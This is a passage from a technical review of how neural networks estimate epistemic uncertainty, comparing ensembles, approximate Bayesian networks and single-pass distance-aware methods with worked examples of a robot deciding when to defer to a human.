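The spread of five networks' predictions can differ from the spread that Bayes' rule would give. One attempt to bring the two closer is the bootstrap, which trains each network on a random sample drawn with replacement from the original data. The networks then differ roughly as they would if the designer had collected new data for each one. In 2016, Osband and colleagues applied this idea to value estimates with bootstrapped DQN, an ensemble whose members learn from different subsets of the agent's experience.

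Each bootstrap sample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that training on fewer distinct examples made their networks worse, and they got good results using only random initial weights and shuffled training data. The bootstrap also cannot add variety that the data lack. If a coin lands heads in its first three tosses, every resample contains only heads, and members that simply fit their samples will all predict heads with certainty.

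*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) adds a second network with fixed random weights to each ensemble member. Training adjusts only the first network, so that the sum of the two fits the data. Near the training examples, the first network learns to cancel the random one. Far from them, training doesn't enforce this cancellation, so each member keeps its own random prediction.

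A case with a single unknown number shows why this can work. Suppose the prior distribution has mean 0 and variance 1, and one measurement, with noise of variance 1, gives 2. By Bayes' rule the posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.5. To imitate it, give each member a fixed random value a from the prior and a target b, which is the measurement plus fresh noise. The member then chooses its adjustable part t to minimize

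(b − a − t)² + t²,

where the second term is a standard penalty on large values. The solution is t = (b − a)/2, so the member predicts a + t = (a + b)/2. Across many members, a has mean 0 and b has mean 2, both with variance 1, so the predictions have mean 1 and variance 0.5, exactly as required. Without the fixed value a, the variance would be only 0.25. The contrast is greatest before any measurement: members without a all settle at 0 and agree completely, while members with it keep the prior variance of 1.

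The match is exact for linear models with Gaussian noise. For deep networks it is approximate, and its accuracy depends on whether the random networks vary in ways that resemble the designer's uncertainty. Very smooth random networks, for example, add little disagreement just beyond the training data.

Five full networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one, although the work can be done in parallel. Other designs reduce the computation by sharing most of the weights among members. The simplest has a common body and several separately trained final layers. In BatchEnsemble, all members share a large weight matrix, and each rescales its entries using two short vectors of its own. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the shared matrix has a million weights and each member adds only 2,000. MIMO trains one network to process several unrelated inputs at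 once. After training, the designer feeds it several copies of the same input and compares the answers.

Ensemble members that share a common body and differ only in their final layers have fewer ways to disagree. If the shared body gives ice and dry pavement the same internal representation, every final layer receives the same input for both, so disagreement between those layers cannot distinguish ice from dry pavement.

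### Does disagreement add anything to a single network?

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared ensembles with other methods on increasingly shifted data. Ensembles generally gave the most reliable uncertainty estimates, but these also became less reliable as the shift grew. Many researchers credited the ensembles' advantage to disagreement among their members, which should rise when the inputs are unfamiliar.

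Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested that explanation. They measured a classifier's uncertainty by 1 − Σp², which is 0 when one class has all the probability. Summed over classes, the variance decomposition splits an ensemble's uncertainty on this measure into disagreement (the variance of the members' predicted probabilities) and the members' average uncertainty. They trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and three on ImageNet. Disagreement was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones. But when they compared familiar and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same, with differences that were either at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. So the rise in disagreement accompanied a rise in the individual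 networks' own uncertainty.

In an ensemble of classifiers, the members' disagreement on an image equals the improvement in Brier score from averaging their predictions. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome, so lower is better. The averaged prediction scores lower than the members do on average, by exactly the variance among their predictions, whichever answer is correct. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network of similar accuracy and found that the two improved on a single small network largely on the same images.

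For a robot that defers when it cannot classify an object, this suggests that one larger network may serve as well as an ensemble. This agrees with the finding of Mucsányi and colleagues that few methods beat an ordinary network's confidence at picking out errors. But the shifted images showed the same classes as the training images, so the experiment did not test objects from new classes. And a policy that outputs a single steering command has no probabilities to indicate its uncertainty. Training it to output a variance as well would mainly capture noise, so disagreement is one of the few signals available.

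### Disagreement in world models

A latent world model compresses camera images into an internal code and predicts how actions will change that code, so an agent can use it to test a plan before acting. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, August 2026) examined whether disagreement among predictors reveals when such predictions are wrong. The main ensemble had five predictors with different random initializations and one shared, fixed image encoder, and the task was to control a simulated running figure.

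Disagreement ranked the prediction errors fairly well when the situations and actions came from a policy trained for the task, and so lay near the training data. The rank correlation was 0.678 (95 percent interval 0.635 to 0.719). Under random behavior it was 0.027 (95 percent interval −0.029 to 0.080), which is indistinguishable from no relation. A further test varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either moved away from the training data.

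A trigger can still be useful when the correlation is near zero under random behavior. If disagreement is high in all the random cases, the agent would defer in every one without needing to rank them. But the score can't be used there to decide which predictions are still safe to act on, and an operator with time for only a few calls would need to know that.

Vakalis got better results with two other families of world model, testing three separately trained runs of each on cases that included departures from familiar situations and actions. The rank correlations were 0.776 and 0.417. Adding a measure of distance from the training data had helped slightly with the original ensemble, but the same formula lowered the correlations in these two families by 0.020 and 0.028. Distance alone did much worse, at 0.521 and 0.140. A designer would therefore do better to start with disagreement and add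 a distance term only after testing it on the model being used.

Planning many steps ahead creates a further problem, because a world model's later predictions start from its earlier ones. Berger and colleagues studied this in Dreamer, a widely used type of agent that learns from its world model's predictions. They trained it on four simulated control tasks, measured disagreement among five predictors, and had the model predict 50 steps without new observations. From unfamiliar starting states, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the gap between the predicted and actual positions of the simulated body grew. The model also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator.

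They explain this by suggesting that the imagined path drifts back towards situations common in training, where the predictors agree. If the robot imagined crossing ice, for instance, its predictions might gradually show dry pavement instead. By contrast, when models directly predict physical quantities such as joint angles, their predictions tend to become unstable far from the training data, and disagreement tends to stay high.

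Disagreement may have fallen at first partly because Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar states for their extreme disagreement, and extreme scores tend to be followed by milder ones. That would not explain why disagreement stayed low while the error kept growing. Choosing states this way also excluded unfamiliar states on which the predictors agreed from the start. When the model received a new observation at every step, its predictions from familiar states stayed accurate, and the initially large errors from unfamiliar states shrank. An agent that plans with such a model should therefore recompute its disagreement score from each new observation and treat low disagreement late in an imagined path as weak evidence that the path is safe.

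## Do approximate Bayesian networks give better estimates?

Where a deep ensemble only resembles a Bayesian posterior, a Bayesian neural network starts from Bayes' rule itself. The designer chooses a prior p(θ), a probability distribution over the network's parameters before it has seen any data. After the data D arrive, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior,

p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) p(θ) / p(D),

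and the network predicts by averaging over all parameter settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,θ) p(θ|D) dθ.

Ordinary training keeps only the most probable setting of the weights, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, and a penalty on large weights serves as the prior.

Epistemic variance can be calculated exactly in a simple linear model. Suppose the outcome is a slope θ times the input x, plus normally distributed noise of variance 1. The prior for θ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the robot has made 99 observations, all at x = 1. Precisions (the inverses of variances) add up, and the prior and each observation contribute 1, so the posterior precision is 100 and the variance of θ is 0.01. The prediction is θx, so its epistemic variance is 0.01x², which is 0.01 at x = 1 and 1 at x = 10. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot would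 act at x = 1 and defer when x is above about 3.2.

A standard Bayesian network's predictions can become more uncertain far from the training data, even though its posterior does not depend on the test input. The variance of θ is 0.01 for every test input, but the variance of the prediction grows with x. *VIDS-Seg* (2026), a paper on heart ultrasound, argues incorrectly that the uncertainty cannot rise because the test input does not enter the posterior.

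For a deep network, the obstacle is p(D), an integral over every possible parameter setting. Trying 10 values for each of only 100 parameters would take 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations. Real networks have millions of parameters, and *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) describes their posteriors as having many separate peaks.

### Approximating the posterior

The best-known shortcut reuses dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed to leave it on afterwards. Their method, Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, works as follows:

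1. Train the network with dropout and a penalty on large weights.
2. Run each new input through the network T times, switching off a fresh random set of units each time.
3. Average the T outputs to get the prediction.
4. Take their variance as the epistemic uncertainty, and add the noise variance if the total is needed.

Gal and Ghahramani showed that training a network with dropout approximately minimizes the KL divergence between the dropout distribution and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities directly to functions. They suggested that a machine sorting letters by zip code, for instance, could pass uncertain inputs to a person. The method is appealing largely because it works on any network already trained with dropout.

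Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions q and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. Usually q gives each weight its own independent bell curve, and training minimizes

−E_q[ln p(D|θ)] + KL(q ‖ p(θ)).

The first term is small when the sampled weights fit the data, and the second is small when q stays near the prior. Minimizing the sum minimizes the divergence from q to the posterior without computing p(D). Each weight needs a mean and a variance, which doubles the number of parameters.

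Assuming that weights are independent can greatly understate uncertainty. Suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best independent approximation gives each a variance of 0.19. For an input where the output is the sum of the two weights, the true variance is 3.8, but the approximation gives 0.38, a tenth of the true value.

A designer can apply the Laplace approximation to a network that has already been trained, and *laplax* (2025) is a software package for doing so. The method measures how sharply the negative log posterior curves around the trained weights and fits a bell curve whose covariance is the inverse of that curvature. In the slope example, the curvature is 100, which gives the exact variance of 0.01. For a network with a million weights, the curvature matrix has a trillion entries, so designers often apply the method only to the last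 layer. This version has the same limitation as an ensemble whose members differ only in their final layers.

Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) introduced SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. SWAG fits a bell curve to the values a network's weights take during training. One recipe, from *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025), trains for 160 passes through the data, then makes 40 more at a constant learning rate and records the weights after each. The average of these snapshots gives the center of the curve, and their scatter gives its width. The designer then samples networks from the curve and averages their predictions. Small datasets may yield too few snapshots. In *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), SWAG gave valid results in every run on one dataset only once the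 training set reached 500 examples.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest to the exact posterior. It treats the network's weights as the position of a particle on a landscape where lower ground is more probable. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion, and then accepts or rejects the new position. If it runs long enough, the recorded positions follow the posterior. But Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) needed several hours on eight graphics processors even for the small image classifiers in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Researchers therefore use HMC mainly as a reference for judging faster methods.

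### What joint predictions reveal

Bayesian networks represent epistemic uncertainty as a distribution over weights. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that only the predictions matter, and that we should examine joint predictions, which are the probabilities of combinations of outcomes.

Suppose the robot is about to cross two stretches of the same unfamiliar surface and predicts a 50 percent chance of slipping on each. If the slips are independent, the chance of slipping on both is 25 percent. If the surface is either always slippery or always safe, and the robot does not know which, the chance is 50 percent. Only in the second case can the robot learn from the first stretch whether it will slip on the next. Osband, Wen and colleagues proved that a network can have a low log loss on single predictions and still lead to decisions no better than random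 guesses, whereas a low log loss on joint predictions, such as the chance of slipping on both stretches, leads to near-optimal decisions.

Their epinet is a small network that a designer attaches to a large one. It receives internal features of the large network and a random vector z, the epistemic index, and adds its output to the large network's scores:

f(x,z) = base(x) + epinet(features(x), z).

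Part of the epinet is trainable and part is fixed and random, as in the randomized priors of the previous section. To measure epistemic uncertainty, the agent runs the large network once, then draws several values of z and compares the results.

On ImageNet, an epinet attached to a finished classifier had a much lower joint log loss than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters in total than two of those networks. Its predictions on single inputs were about as good as the classifier's. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) also reports better joint predictions from epinets than from an ensemble. Neither result shows that the spread of an epinet's predictions over z identifies the states in which an agent will act wrongly, so a designer who wants to use that spread to trigger deferral would have to test this separately.

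### Does the spread shrink with experience?

If the robot repeated its 99 observations, the exact variance of the slope would fall from 0.01 to 1/199, or about 0.005. But Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved that duplicating the whole dataset doesn't change the distribution dropout produces when the dropout rate and training settings are fixed.

Dropout's variance need not shrink with more data, as a model with a single weight shows. Suppose dropout removes the weight half the time, and every observation at x = 1 equals 2. Least squares sets the weight to 2, so the prediction at x = 1 is 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 1 whether there is one observation or a million. In Gal and Ghahramani's theory, the penalty on large weights weakens as data accumulate, which the proof leaves out. But here a weaker penalty would only increase the variance, by letting the weight rise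 towards 2.

Defenders respond by learning the dropout rate from the data. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, added a term to the training loss that favors high rates when data are scarce and has less influence as data accumulate. On points scattered around a straight line, the learned rates fell from nearly 0.5 with 10 points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty fell too. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer accept that this improves the approximation but note that it comes with no guarantee about its speed or error. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) makes a stronger criticism, reporting that the dropout posterior gave the true model zero probability on test problems with known solutions.

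A score on the wrong scale can still work for a robot whose policy never changes, because the designer can set the threshold to match the score. The objection is more serious for an agent that learns from its mentor. After a month of practice on ice, the robot should call its mentor less often, but with a fixed dropout rate it may not.

Agents that learn the value of each state face another problem, which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer show would remain even with exact inference at each step. Suppose the robot stands one step before the ice, moving on brings no immediate reward, and its estimate of the next state's value has a variance of 4. The present state should have the same variance. But a common training method draws the two values independently and minimizes their squared difference, which on average is

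(difference of the means)² + variance now + 4.

The minimum now has zero variance, so a trigger based on this estimate would not fire until the robot was on the ice. Ensembles with randomized priors avoid this problem because each member learns from its own estimate of the next state.

### When averaging makes predictions worse

A closer approximation to the posterior can make a network less accurate under shift. Izmailov and colleagues report an example from earlier work with HMC. A Bayesian network beat the MAP solution by more than 5 percentage points on familiar CIFAR-10 photographs, but on heavily pixelated versions it was right 44 percent of the time, against 69 percent for MAP.

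Their explanation begins with pixels that are black in every training image, like the corners of scanned digits. The weights attached to such a pixel always multiply zero, so the training data don't affect them and their posterior is the same as the prior. If noise later brightens the pixel, each sampled network multiplies it by a different random number and passes the result to the next layer. MAP training avoids this because its penalty pushes the unused weights to zero. The same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data, and image noise tends to break such patterns.

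Deep ensembles avoid this problem because they average several MAP solutions. SWAG and MC dropout also stay close to ordinary training. A prior with low variance along directions in which the training inputs barely vary made the HMC networks competitive with ensembles on many of the shifts, but did not entirely remove the problem.

These comparisons are mostly of accuracy, and a trigger needs something else. Add a second input to the slope example, always 0 in training, and its weight keeps a variance of 1. If that input later rises to 3, the average prediction doesn't move, but the epistemic variance grows by 9 and the robot defers. That would be a needless alarm if the input were a speck on the lens. But suppose it is an ice sensor that never registered anything in training. Every member of an ordinary ensemble may have learned to ignore it, so they would agree and the robot would drive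 on. The result of Izmailov and colleagues is therefore a strong argument against acting on the Bayesian average under shift, and a much weaker one against using disagreement to decide when to stop. (In deep ReLU networks the average itself also moves, because the random contributions no longer cancel.)

### Uncertainty far from the data

Even an exact posterior can be confident on inputs unlike the training data. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, describe a learner that considers only two functions, which differ everywhere. Data from one small region can identify the right function, and the learner is then certain everywhere, even where it has seen no data.

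The 99 observations at x = 1 are another example of this. The table gives the exact epistemic variance under three priors, each with variance 1 at x = 1.

| What the prior assumes | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome is the same for every x | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The outcome is a slope times x | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Outcomes are similar only for nearby x | 0.64 | 0.01 | 1 |

The third row uses a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which makes two outcomes less correlated the farther apart their inputs are. Only this prior makes the robot uncertain wherever it lacks data. The second row's prior, for example, leaves it completely certain at x = 0, where it has no observations.

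D'Angelo and Henning found that very wide ReLU networks, for which exact inference is possible, do not behave as the third row describes. HMC on networks of ordinary width gave similar results, so poor approximation does not explain this behavior. In a test on handwritten digits, the most uncertain digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. This comparison of extremes shows only that the uncertainties of the two sets overlap. Networks with cosine units behaved much like the RBF kernel, but on problems with few dimensions.

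They also argue that good generalization can conflict with caution far from the data. On data from a repeating curve, a prior that favored repeating functions had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF prior, but its uncertainty no longer showed where the data were. Its confidence far from the data is correct only if the curve keeps repeating there, and is dangerous otherwise.

Defenders of approximate Bayesian networks can reply that averaging over the posterior still reduces the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ordinary ReLU networks. Gal and Ghahramani made this case with a sketch of a point far from the data. Suppose one action's score exceeds another's by θx, where θ has a normal posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. When x is very large, each sampled θ gives one action almost all the probability. But θ is positive in only 84 percent of samples,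 so the first action's average probability approaches 0.84 rather than 1. If the standard deviation were 0.1, that average would still be almost 1.

Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compared five Bayesian and four ordinary scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs, using digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The Bayesian scores did better than their ordinary counterparts when there were 5,000 or fewer training images. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) changes the prior by adding imagined data in regions the agent has not visited, to keep its uncertainty there from vanishing.

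### Recent comparisons under shift

*Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) also found a conflict between prediction and caution, in networks trained to predict a number from text, photographs of faces or measurements of red wine. The unfamiliar inputs were news texts, CIFAR photographs and white wines. One method kept the covariance of its weights tied to the variational objective, and its epistemic variance separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with AUROCs of 0.88, 0.91 and 0.95. Another method used whatever covariance gave the best predictions. This improved predictions on familiar inputs by 0.06 to 1.28 nats, but the AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.74. A designer who selects a Bayesian network by its score on familiar test data may therefore pick the worse trigger for deferral. The test was also fairly easy, because the unfamiliar inputs came from entirely different datasets, and the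 shifts that endanger a robot can be much subtler.

For time series such as sensor readings, *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) trained three Bayesian encoders on different sources and tested them across eight domains. Overall, uncertainty rose with distance from the training data, but not at every step, so a single threshold could flag a mild shift and miss a larger one.

Ensembles remain hard to beat. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, concludes that variational networks do worse than ensembles under shift. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that methods inspired by the Laplace approximation typically do worse too, and notes that many comparisons leave ensembles out, even though it proposes a competing method. The ranking of methods can also depend on the size of the shift. For Bayesian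 adapters in language models, *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) found that the Laplace approximation was best calibrated near the training data, but that its own method did better on three of four larger shifts.

### The cost of one decision

A moving agent needs its uncertainty estimate before its next action. Suppose one pass through a robot's network takes 20 milliseconds and the robot's computer can run only one pass at a time. The table uses the sample counts from *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a comparison of fourteen methods, and for HMC the 90 samples that Izmailov and colleagues kept.

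| Method | Full passes per decision | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | 1 | just over 20 ms |
| Epinet | 1 | just over 20 ms |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 100 ms |
| MC dropout in every layer | 20 | 400 ms |
| Variational inference | 20 | 400 ms |
| SWAG | 30 | 600 ms |
| HMC | 90 | 1,800 ms |

At a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, the robot covers 60 centimetres while it computes a dropout estimate and 2.7 metres while it computes an HMC estimate. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the dropout passes can run in parallel, in which case they take no longer than an ordinary prediction. But *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that devices with limited resources may not be able to do this. In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) also give slow inference as one reason to use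 something other than Bayesian networks, though they advocate their own alternatives.

Dropout is almost as fast as last-layer Laplace if the designer applies it only before the final layer, because the robot then repeats only that layer. But it also has the same limitation as other last-layer methods.

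## Can a single network sense its distance from the training data?

The delivery robot travels 15 centimetres while the five networks of an ensemble run one after another, but only 3 centimetres while one network runs. Several methods therefore try to get an epistemic estimate from a single pass through a single network. Their designers want the estimate to rise as an input moves away from the training data, a property that Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, call distance awareness. They define it as

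u(x) = v(d(x)),

where d(x) is the average distance between the input x and the training data, and v is a function that rises with distance. Taken literally, the average is a poor choice. If half the training examples lie at −10 and half at 10, the familiar point 10 and the empty point 0 both have an average distance of 10. In practice the methods respond mostly to the distance from nearby examples.

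Liu and colleagues justify the property with a worst-case argument. If a classifier has no information about the outcomes in unfamiliar regions, and those outcomes may be as unfavorable to its forecast as possible, its best forecast there gives every outcome the same probability. It can switch to that forecast only if it can detect that the region is unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues concede that this forecast is too cautious when an unfamiliar input resembles a familiar one, such as a pickup truck for a network trained on other trucks.

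An ordinary classifier is not distance-aware. Its confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between classes, and an input can be far from both that boundary and every training example.

### Feature collapse

Most of these methods measure distance between features, the numbers that the last hidden layer passes to the output layer. They fail if the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, a problem called feature collapse.

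Suppose every input has two coordinates. In the training data, the first is 1 on surfaces that grip and −1 on surfaces that slip, and the second is always 0. A network that keeps only the first coordinate classifies every example correctly, but it gives (1, 100) the same features as (1, 0). Any score computed from the features therefore rates (1, 100) as familiar, even though it is 100 away from (1, 0). Ordinary training doesn't encourage the network to keep the second coordinate. Similarly, an agent that always finds a coin in the same place may never need to represent the coin.

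Some training methods even reward collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) showed this for models that place a Gaussian process on top of a network's features. Once such a model fits the data, the rest of its loss falls as the features of the training examples move onto a single line. In a test with two clusters of points, an unconstrained network squashed the whole plane onto a line, and a point from an empty area landed among the training examples.

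They also trained two models of this kind on CIFAR-10 photographs and used the models' uncertainty to pick out photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The AUROCs were 0.498 and 0.876, and rose to 0.959 and 0.958 with networks constrained to roughly preserve distances. The constrained networks also had a different architecture, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain.

### Limiting how much distances can change

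The constraint is called bi-Lipschitz. If h(x) stands for the features of x, it requires that for every pair of inputs

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖,

with L₁ greater than zero. The lower bound prevents collapse by keeping different inputs apart. In the example, the left side is 100 L₁ and the middle is 0, so no positive L₁ satisfies it. The upper bound prevents small changes, such as camera noise, from causing large changes in the features, which could set off needless alarms.

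Residual connections make the lower bound easier to achieve. A residual block adds its input to whatever it computes, so its output is x + g(x). If g multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most α, the block leaves them between (1 − α) and (1 + α) times as far apart. For B blocks in a row, the factors are (1 − α)ᴮ and (1 + α)ᴮ. With α = 0.5 and 10 blocks, two inputs that start 100 apart can end up anywhere from 0.1 to about 5,770 apart, so the guarantee is loose. At α = 1, the lower bound is zero. For example, a block with g(x) = (0, −x₂) erases the second coordinate, which brings back the original collapse.

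Spectral normalization keeps α down by limiting each weight matrix's largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. At every training step, the method estimates this value and, if it exceeds a limit c, scales the matrix down until it equals c. The lower bound is positive only if α is below 1, but van Amersfoort and colleagues set c to 3, the lowest value that did not significantly affect accuracy. Their networks also included downsampling steps that do not satisfy the constraint. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a network with fewer features than inputs cannot preserve every distance, and add that a strict limit can make a network too inflexible to learn well. The theorem therefore suggests why spectral normalization might help, but does not guarantee that a practical network avoids collapse.

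An older alternative, the gradient penalty, raises the training loss when the gradient of an output with respect to the input differs in size from a fixed value. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) describes a version in which this output is the sum of the input's similarities to all classes. Such a penalty cannot rule out collapse by itself. A function that returns only the input's first coordinate ignores all the others, but its gradient has size 1 everywhere, so it satisfies a penalty whose fixed value is 1. The penalty can also disrupt training. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that a method with this penalty failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and that replacing the penalty with spectral normalization, along with careful tuning, made training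 possible.

### From features to a score

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) introduced DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification). DUQ keeps a centroid for each class, which is a running average of the features of its training examples. In simplified form, an input's similarity to a class is exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance from the input's features to the class centroid. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the highest similarity, so an input 0.5 from the nearest centroid scores 0.12, and one 3 away scores 0.99.

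Suppose two centroids are 6 apart. An ambiguous input halfway between them is 3 from each, so it also scores 0.99. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues criticize DUQ in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) because its score cannot distinguish ambiguity from unfamiliarity. DUQ also needs classes, so it does not suit a policy that outputs a steering angle.

Liu and colleagues' SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process that uses an RBF kernel on the features. With a single noise-free training example, the exact Gaussian process has variance 1 − exp(−r²) at distance r from the example, which is 0 at the example, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and almost 1 at a distance of 3. The predicted scores also return to zero far from the data, so the class probabilities become nearly equal.

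To save computation, SNGP approximates the Gaussian process by a linear model on a fixed number of random cosine features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated a problem with this approximation on a curve with a gap in the middle of its training data. With 1,000 examples, SNGP's approximation was very uncertain in the gap. With a million examples, it was about as confident there as near the data, although none of the new examples fell in the gap. Similarly, more driving on dry pavement could lower the robot's uncertainty about ice.

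Their own method, DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), avoids this by summarizing the training data in a small set of learned reference points, called inducing points, and keeping the original kernel. Its uncertainty in the gap was similar for both dataset sizes. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, and one pass through the training data took 107 seconds, compared with 103 seconds for an ordinary network. DUE can also predict quantities such as angles.

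DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), from Mukhoti and colleagues, keeps the ordinary softmax output layer. The designer trains the network with spectral normalization, then fits one bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class. A low density under these distributions indicates epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of the softmax output measures aleatoric uncertainty. A robot using DDU would check the density first, because the softmax entropy can take any value on unfamiliar inputs.

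Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each score distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from images in three other datasets. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 25 runs.

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
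| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five, total entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
| Ensemble of five, mutual information | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

DDU roughly matched the ensemble with a fifth of the computation, but DUQ did worse than an ordinary network on all three sets. Van Amersfoort and colleagues ran a separate comparison on the house numbers, in which SNGP scored 0.940, DUE 0.958 and an ensemble 0.967. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that a well-constrained feature space matters more than an elaborate output layer.

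### Do the scores reveal mistakes?

Detecting images from another dataset is easier than detecting a network's own errors. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested error detection under gradual shifts in the data. They call it calibration, but they mainly used the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones, which measures ranking.

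Two of the tests used CIFAR photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. In the other two, the network had to label every pixel of a street scene. One used real photographs from Cityscapes, again with artificial corruptions. The other used the driving simulator CARLA, where the networks were trained on midday scenes and then tested on scenes with a lower sun and heavier rain.

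| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| MC dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DUQ scored 0.773 on CIFAR-10 and failed to train on CIFAR-100. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP was the only single-pass method that consistently beat softmax entropy, but on CARLA SNGP was slightly behind. DDU came last in every column. On CARLA it was slightly worse than chance, so it tended to assign lower uncertainty to pixels the network labelled wrongly than to pixels it labelled correctly.

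The two sets of results are compatible because an input's distance from the training data is different from how hard it is to label. A network can easily label a street at dusk that is far from its training data, yet struggle with a familiar kind of pedestrian at noon. Postels and colleagues attribute DDU's weakness to features carrying a lot of information that is irrelevant to whether the prediction is right. SNGP's score comes from its predictions, so it also reflects how close an input is to the boundary between classes. Mucsányi and colleagues describe DUQ's score as depending only on the distance to the nearest centroid, and DUQ also ranked errors slightly worse than softmax entropy on CIFAR-10. A designer who uses DDU's density as the only trigger should therefore expect the agent to defer on unfamiliar inputs it could handle and fail to defer on familiar inputs it gets wrong.

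Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of the constraint in networks that classified rotated handwritten digits. A stronger constraint did not clearly improve the ranking of errors for DUQ, SNGP or DDU, and for DUQ a stronger penalty went with worse ranking (a rank correlation of −0.83). If these methods worked because they preserve distances, a stronger constraint should generally have improved the ranking.

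Newer evidence is more favorable. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) added spectral normalization to eight methods and compared distances between inputs with distances between their features. Among the closest quarter of input pairs, the rank correlation between the two distances rose by 0.15 to 0.35 in all eight methods, while ordinary weight decay left it unchanged. In the four methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network's features, the correlation between the estimates and the expected excess error also rose, by 0.10 to 0.11.

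### Distance between pixels and difference in meaning

The usefulness of the bi-Lipschitz constraint depends on the distance it preserves. Liu and colleagues call for a distance that reflects meaningful differences, such as how much two sentences differ in meaning. But spectral normalization controls Euclidean distance, which for images is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding pixels.

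Suppose the robot's camera records a million brightness values from 0 to 255. If slightly brighter sunshine raises every value by 5, the new image is √(1,000,000 × 5²) = 5,000 away from the old one. If a patch of ice changes 10,000 values by 30 each, the distance is √(10,000 × 30²) = 3,000. This measure wrongly places the sunnier image further from the robot's training data than the icy one, and a network that preserved distances perfectly would reproduce this error in its features.

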